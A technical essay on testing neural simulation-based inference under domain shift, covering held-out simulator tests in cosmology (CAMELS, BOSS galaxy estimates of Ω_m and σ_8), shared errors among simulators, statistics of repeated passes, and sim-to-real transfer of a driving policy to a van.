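Labelled real data get around this limit. In the example with the offset of 0.1, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 and researchers know the true t for four real observations. The average difference between x and t then gives the offset to within about 0.025. Such calibration pairs can come from a slower or more expensive measurement of the same quantity, but none exist for Ω_m.

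RoPE, which uses calibration pairs, compares real and simulated observations through features that a network has learned, and matches them by optimal transport. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) report in *MA-SBI* that RoPE collapsed when it had only a few pairs. They tested their own re-implementation, so part of the failure could come from their version.

Their alternative, MA-SBI, uses side information instead of known parameters, such as the instructions given to people in an experiment or health bulletins about a new virus variant. A network turns this text into a correction, subtracts it from the observation, and passes the result to an ordinary posterior network. In a simulated study of how people make quick decisions, the correction closed 101% of the gap between an uncorrected network and an ideal one, compared with 80% for RoPE. But RoPE did better on a simulated epidemic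 with weekend reporting delays. The delays rearranged the data in a way that RoPE could learn from the calibration pairs.

To learn the correction, the basic version of MA-SBI needs each observation paired with a simulator run at the same inputs. Arunkumar and colleagues had such pairs because they made their test observations by shifting simulated data. With real observations, the matching inputs would normally include the unknown parameters. In theory, uninformative text does not make the estimate worse, but weakly informative text can do so in practice. In one benchmark, errors in the learned correction outweighed the little information the text added.

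For real COVID data, Arunkumar and colleagues used a variant that doesn't need matched runs. It estimates the corrections from the differences between past observations and the simulator's best predictions. On 284 observations, this reduced the predictive score from 6.93 to 3.16 (lower is better). The score measures how well the corrected model predicts the observed data. It can't be used to check whether the inferred parameters are right, because their true values are unknown.

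## What passing the test says about real data

Researchers who test a network on a held-out simulator usually hope to use it on real observations. They reason that if a network trained on simulator A also works on simulator B, it should work on them too.

The test measures the gap between m_A and m_B, the average labels that ideal networks learn from the two simulators. The error on real data depends on the gap between m_A and the corresponding average for the real process, which nobody can calculate. Trusting a network on real data because it passed the test therefore also requires assuming that reality differs from A only in ways, and by amounts, that the test on B has covered, and no test between simulators can check this assumption.

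A failure is easier to interpret than a pass. If a network trained on A fails on B, even though the set-ups match and a network trained on B does well there, then the first network depends on something in A's recipe or code that B lacks. This conclusion needs no assumption about reality. It doesn't prove that the network would fail on real data, since reality might resemble A more than B, but nobody could know that in advance. A pass shows that the network tolerates the differences between A and B, but not how it would respond to a change in anything they share.

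### A network that passed until a third simulator arrived

In 2021, members of the CAMELS project trained a network on IllustrisTNG to estimate Ω_m and σ_8 from maps of all the matter in a slice of the simulation, about 120 million light-years wide and 24 million thick. Networks of this kind had an average error of 3.4% for Ω_m and 2.4% for σ_8 on new IllustrisTNG maps. Always answering 0.80 for σ_8 would give an average error of 13%, so the networks were clearly extracting information about it from the maps. The network was about as accurate on SIMBA, and one trained on SIMBA did equally well on IllustrisTNG. At the time, CAMELS had no other large suites of simulations that included gas.

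In 2023, Ni and colleagues tested this network on Astrid runs with the standard values, Ω_m = 0.30 and σ_8 = 0.80, and found the failure described earlier. The network's estimates of σ_8 were biased on these runs and on 27 Magneticum runs, although its estimates of Ω_m on Astrid were correct.

The standard values of Ω_m and σ_8 both lie in the middle of the training range, which is roughly what a network would predict if it could extract no information from Astrid's maps. The correct Ω_m is therefore weak evidence that the network works on Astrid, as it was for the standard CROCODILE runs. The error in σ_8 is more informative, because without information from the maps the network would have predicted about 0.80, which is correct. Some feature of the maps must have shifted its prediction away from that value.

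Comparing the maps would not have predicted the network's failure on Astrid. The runs in the three suites started from the same initial fluctuations, so Ni and colleagues could subtract one map from another, and Astrid's maps were closer to IllustrisTNG's than SIMBA's were. They suspect that the network relies on a feature that only IllustrisTNG and SIMBA share. If so, that feature could be far fainter than the displaced gas that accounts for most of the difference between two maps.

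Good results on several training simulators don't show that a network will work on one it wasn't trained on. Ni and colleagues also trained a network on gas temperature maps from IllustrisTNG and SIMBA together. It did well on both suites but worse on Astrid, especially for σ_8. It still beat the networks trained on either suite alone, which they take as a sign that it had not sorted the maps into two kinds and applied a separate rule to each. But a network that did this could also beat the single-suite networks. If it couldn't clearly classify an Astrid map as either kind, it would average its two rules, and the average is more accurate than either rule when one gives too high a value and the other is too low by a similar amount.

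### Simulators with common ancestors

A pass would mean more if each simulator were an independent attempt to describe nature, but modellers reuse one another's work. Nagamine and colleagues point out that SIMBA's code and Astrid's both descend from Gadget-3. Their own CROCODILE runs on a modified version of its successor, Gadget-4. Modellers also borrow rules for the physics. Astrid takes its rule for wind speed from Illustris, the predecessor of IllustrisTNG, and its rule for the kicks from slowly feeding black holes largely from IllustrisTNG, with different numbers. Magneticum's code also belongs to the Gadget family, so the similar errors on Astrid and Magneticum may have one cause and count as a single failure.

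Modellers also tune their recipes to much the same observations, and this can make a test between simulators either too strict or too lenient. Suppose that a network relies on some quantity c. Each simulator's value of c differs from nature's by an error b that all of them share, plus an independent error of typical size s. The typical differences are then

between two simulators: √2·s

between a simulator and nature: √(b² + s²).

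If b is zero, two simulators typically differ by 1.4 times as much as either differs from nature, so the test is stricter than it needs to be. Tuning pushes b towards zero for the quantities that modellers tune, but b can be large for others. With s = 0.1 and b = 0.3, two simulators typically differ by 0.14, but each differs from nature by 0.32. Comparing more simulators gives a better estimate of s but no information about b.

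Simulators have shared errors before. For example, galaxies in early simulations had too many stars. A network trained on one of those simulators could have passed a test on another and still learned a relation that holds in no real galaxy.

### How much a run of passes can prove

The most favourable assumption is that reality is one more random draw from the population that supplied the test simulators. Let p be the probability that the network fails on a draw. It then passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with n passes, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

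p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Passes without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

The most plausible failure rate is lower than these upper limits. If every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of failing on the next draw after n passes is 1/(n + 2), which is 17% after four passes and 8% after ten. Even so, few cosmologists would publish a value of Ω_m with a 17% chance that the method had failed.

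The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Training on one of the six suites (IllustrisTNG, SIMBA, Astrid, Magneticum, SWIFT-EAGLE and CROCODILE) leaves five for testing, and passing all five would still be consistent with a failure rate of 45%. If four simulators count as only two independent tests because of their common ancestry, passing all four would be consistent with a failure rate of 78%.

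Choosing the network after seeing the results weakens the evidence further. A network that passes each test with probability one half has a 1 in 16 chance of passing all four. But if researchers train ten such networks, and their results are independent, there is a 48% chance that at least one passes all four. The record of de Santi and colleagues' Astrid network is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than the same record from a network chosen in advance.

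### Networks applied to observed galaxies

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) also applied their networks to real data, in *Inferring Cosmological Parameters on SDSS via Domain-Generalized Neural Networks and Lightcone Simulations*. They estimated Ω_m and σ_8 from the northern part of LOWZ, the BOSS survey's sample of relatively nearby galaxies. The networks received each galaxy's position and stellar mass and a few facts about its nearest neighbours.

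Most of the training data came from L-PICOLA, a fast, approximate gravity program. Lee and colleagues ran it 1,500 times and rotated and reflected the results to make 9,000 catalogues. They added 18 catalogues from three runs of the more accurate Gadget. All the catalogues imitated the survey's shape, its blind spots and the galaxies it misses. To make the networks treat both programs alike, they added a penalty to the loss:

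penalty = Σ |g(x_i) − g(x_j)| / |y_i − y_j|.

Here i runs over L-PICOLA catalogues and j over Gadget catalogues, g gives the network's features, and y stands for the two cosmological parameters. Dividing by the difference in parameters gives the most weight to pairs with nearly the same cosmology. Unlike MMD, this penalty needs labels from both programs, but it is less likely to match catalogues whose labels differ.

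Neither program simulates galaxies, so Lee and colleagues added them to the halos using one of two rules. Rank matching gives the heaviest halo the stellar mass of the heaviest observed galaxy, the second-heaviest halo that of the second-heaviest galaxy, and so on. The other rule calculates stellar mass from halo mass, using a relation that earlier work had derived from a different survey. This relation stays the same for every cosmology. For each rule, they trained 25 networks from different random starting weights. The two groups were almost equally accurate on simulated test catalogues. Errors in Ω_m were 3.2% for rank matching and 2.7% for the fixed relation, and errors in σ_8 were 1.3% for both.

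The table shows the networks' estimates for BOSS and for MD-Patchy, a set of artificial catalogues that other researchers built to imitate the survey. MD-Patchy was not used to train these networks, and its true values are 0.307 and 0.829. For comparison, the Planck satellite, which measured the light left over from the Big Bang, gave 0.315 ± 0.007 and 0.811 ± 0.006.

| Training | Ω_m, MD-Patchy | Ω_m, BOSS | σ_8, MD-Patchy | σ_8, BOSS |
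|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank matching, with penalty | 0.327 ± 0.070 | 0.339 ± 0.056 | 0.822 ± 0.071 | 0.801 ± 0.061 |
| Rank matching, without | 0.365 ± 0.055 | 0.357 ± 0.044 | 0.875 ± 0.054 | 0.858 ± 0.045 |
| Fixed relation, with penalty | 0.236 ± 0.046 | 0.227 ± 0.035 | 0.784 ± 0.038 | 0.743 ± 0.039 |
| Fixed relation, without | 0.199 ± 0.024 | 0.196 ± 0.021 | 0.715 ± 0.016 | 0.705 ± 0.019 |

With the penalty, the estimate of Ω_m from the real BOSS data depends heavily on the rule for how galaxies occupy halos. The two rules give values that differ by 0.112, more than a quarter of the range covered in training. The networks had learned to tolerate a change of gravity program. Comparing L-PICOLA with Gadget could not have revealed their dependence on the rule, because in each experiment the catalogues from both programs used the same one.

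Networks trained with the same rule also disagreed about BOSS, although they scored alike on simulated catalogues. Pierre and colleagues used such disagreement as a warning sign in their own analysis of BOSS galaxies. Lee and colleagues included it in the error bars above, which is partly why they are so wide. They also report Ω_m from the single rank-matching network that adapted best to Gadget, 0.282 ± 0.014. Its error bar is a quarter as wide as the ensemble's 0.056, partly because it leaves out the disagreement between networks. The networks' individual error estimates for BOSS were about as large as that disagreement, so the omission doesn't explain the whole difference. This network's error estimate was also unusually small. It was chosen using catalogues from only three Gadget runs. For the fixed relation, the best-adapted network gave σ_8 as 0.775 ± 0.0003. Its error bar is about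 130 times smaller than the ensemble's, but the ensemble's result is much easier to defend.

### What a held-out simulator can do

The same table is also the best argument for testing on held-out simulators. In every row, the estimates for MD-Patchy and BOSS are close. If Planck's values are right, the two errors had the same sign in all eight comparisons and differed by at most about 0.025. Testing the fixed relation on MD-Patchy would have shown that it makes Ω_m too low. From the BOSS data alone, that relation's estimate of 0.227 ± 0.035 looks better than 0.339 ± 0.056 because its error bar is smaller.

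In cosmology, this kind of warning can come only from a simulator, because only simulated data have known answers. Checks that need no labels can show that data are unfamiliar, but not how far off the estimate is. Simulators can also produce hundreds of universes with different values of Ω_m, while astronomers can observe only one universe.

MD-Patchy was a good proxy partly because its makers had tuned it to reproduce the clustering of BOSS galaxies. They did this tuning at a single assumed cosmology, with Ω_m = 0.307. The catalogues' resemblance to BOSS does not prove that the real value is 0.307, because tuning the galaxies can compensate for a wrong cosmology.

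Planck's measurement provides a partial, independent check because it depends on the standard cosmological model but not on any recipe for placing galaxies in halos. The penalty brought all four estimates closer to Planck's values on BOSS and closer to the known true values on MD-Patchy. This is better evidence for alignment than a smaller gap between the training simulators would be, since Ghosh and Nachman found that an adversary could shrink such a gap without bringing a third simulator any closer.

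Agreement with Planck is weaker evidence when the error bar is wide. An estimate of 0.339 ± 0.056 is within one standard deviation of any value from 0.283 to 0.395. Other analyses of BOSS that Lee and colleagues cite gave central values from 0.267 to 0.338. The check also loses its independence if researchers use it to choose between methods. Lee and colleagues prefer rank matching partly because its results are closer to Planck's, and partly because it does not build in a relation derived for one particular cosmology. One reason to measure σ_8 with galaxies is to test whether the result agrees with Planck's, and a method chosen because it agrees cannot provide that test.

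### Trying the policy on a real vehicle

Engineers have an advantage over cosmologists because they can test a policy on the real machine, but the earlier hardware tests with robot arms showed that the results still need careful interpretation. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy in the simulator CARLA and ran it on a full-size electric van. They divide the difference between simulation and reality into two largely independent parts: a gap in sensing and dynamics, which covers what the policy receives as input and how the vehicle responds, and a gap in task and geometry, which covers the roads, the traffic and the manoeuvres required.

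Researchers who moved a driving policy from the CARLA simulator to a van argue that converting the real inputs and outputs into the form used in simulation can close the gap in sensing and dynamics without any training on real roads. In CARLA, the policy first learned from a perfect overhead map of its surroundings. On the van, a program labels each pixel of a camera image as road, vehicle and so on, then projects the labels onto flat ground to make a similar map. The policy outputs a speed and the curvature κ of the desired path, and a controller turns κ into a steering angle, arctan(L·κ), where L is the distance between the axles. A bend of 10-metre radius then takes 16 degrees of steering in the simulated car and 20 degrees in the longer van, with no change to the policy.

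In CARLA, the original policy completed 57% of its test routes. Success fell to 37% with the new outputs, and to 27% when the camera-based map was added. On the real van, the policy succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts to follow a car, 16 of 20 to avoid an obstacle, and 15 of 20 to handle a stop sign. These higher rates don't show that the policy drives better in reality, because the CARLA routes ran through dense traffic with signals, while the van performed isolated manoeuvres with its speed capped at 15 km/h. Huang and colleagues also say that the two sets of results are not comparable. Measuring the gap in sensing and dynamics requires testing the same manoeuvres in CARLA and on the road.

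All the real trials used one van, at one site, on one day. Even if they were independent, 18 successes in 20 would be compatible with a true success rate between about 68% and 99%.

The trials also showed a much larger gap between this policy and a rival trained on a simpler reward than the success rates in CARLA had. At the stop sign, the safety driver had to intervene in 4 of 20 attempts with this policy and in 16 of 20 with the rival. In CARLA, the two policies had succeeded in 8 and 6 of 30 runs, and none of the runs had ended because of a stop sign. The rival did hit things harder in CARLA, at 5.8 km/h on average compared with 1.5.

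A simulator's known answers remain useful even when real trials are possible. CARLA supplies the correct map, so Huang and colleagues could measure how well their camera-based map matched it. The area marked as road in both maps was only 35% of the area marked as road in either. They had no correct map of the real road, so they measured how much the reconstructed road overlapped from one frame to the next. The overlap was 94%, but a reconstruction can be consistent between frames and still be wrong.

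Huang and colleagues also prove a lower limit on real performance. One of its terms allows a loss of 2R·δ/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward per step, γ is the discount factor, and δ measures how much the reconstructed maps differ between simulation and reality, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. They used γ = 0.98, so a δ of 0.01 allows a loss of 50R, which is the most the policy could earn. The proof is useful for identifying which errors to reduce, but it guarantees little in practice, and estimating δ requires real data.

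### What an author may claim

In the table below, a network passes on simulator B if its error is close to that of a network trained on B and its chi-squared is near 1.

| Outcome | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The network fails on B, where a network trained on B does well | The network relies on something specific to A's recipe or code. Its accuracy on real data is unknown, and its stated uncertainty is no guide. |
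| A network trained on B does badly there too | B's data carry little information about the label, or this design cannot extract it. The test says little about transfer. |
| The network passes on B | It tolerates the differences between A and B, for the labels and parameter ranges tested. |
| It passes for Ω_m and fails for σ_8 | The claim covers Ω_m only, and only if the test varied Ω_m. |
| It passes on several simulators | It has not failed on any of the simulators named. The author should list the code, rules and calibration data they share, and state whether the choice of network came before or after the tests. |
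| It passes, but equally good networks or equally defensible recipes disagree on the real data | The real value is uncertain by at least the spread of their answers. |
| It passes, and its real estimate agrees with an independent measurement | The two results are consistent, to within the larger error bar. This counts as a check only if the measurement played no part in choosing the network or the recipe. |
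| It passes, and its real estimate disagrees with an independent measurement | The network, the simulators, the other measurement or the accepted theory may be wrong. The disagreement alone does not show which. |
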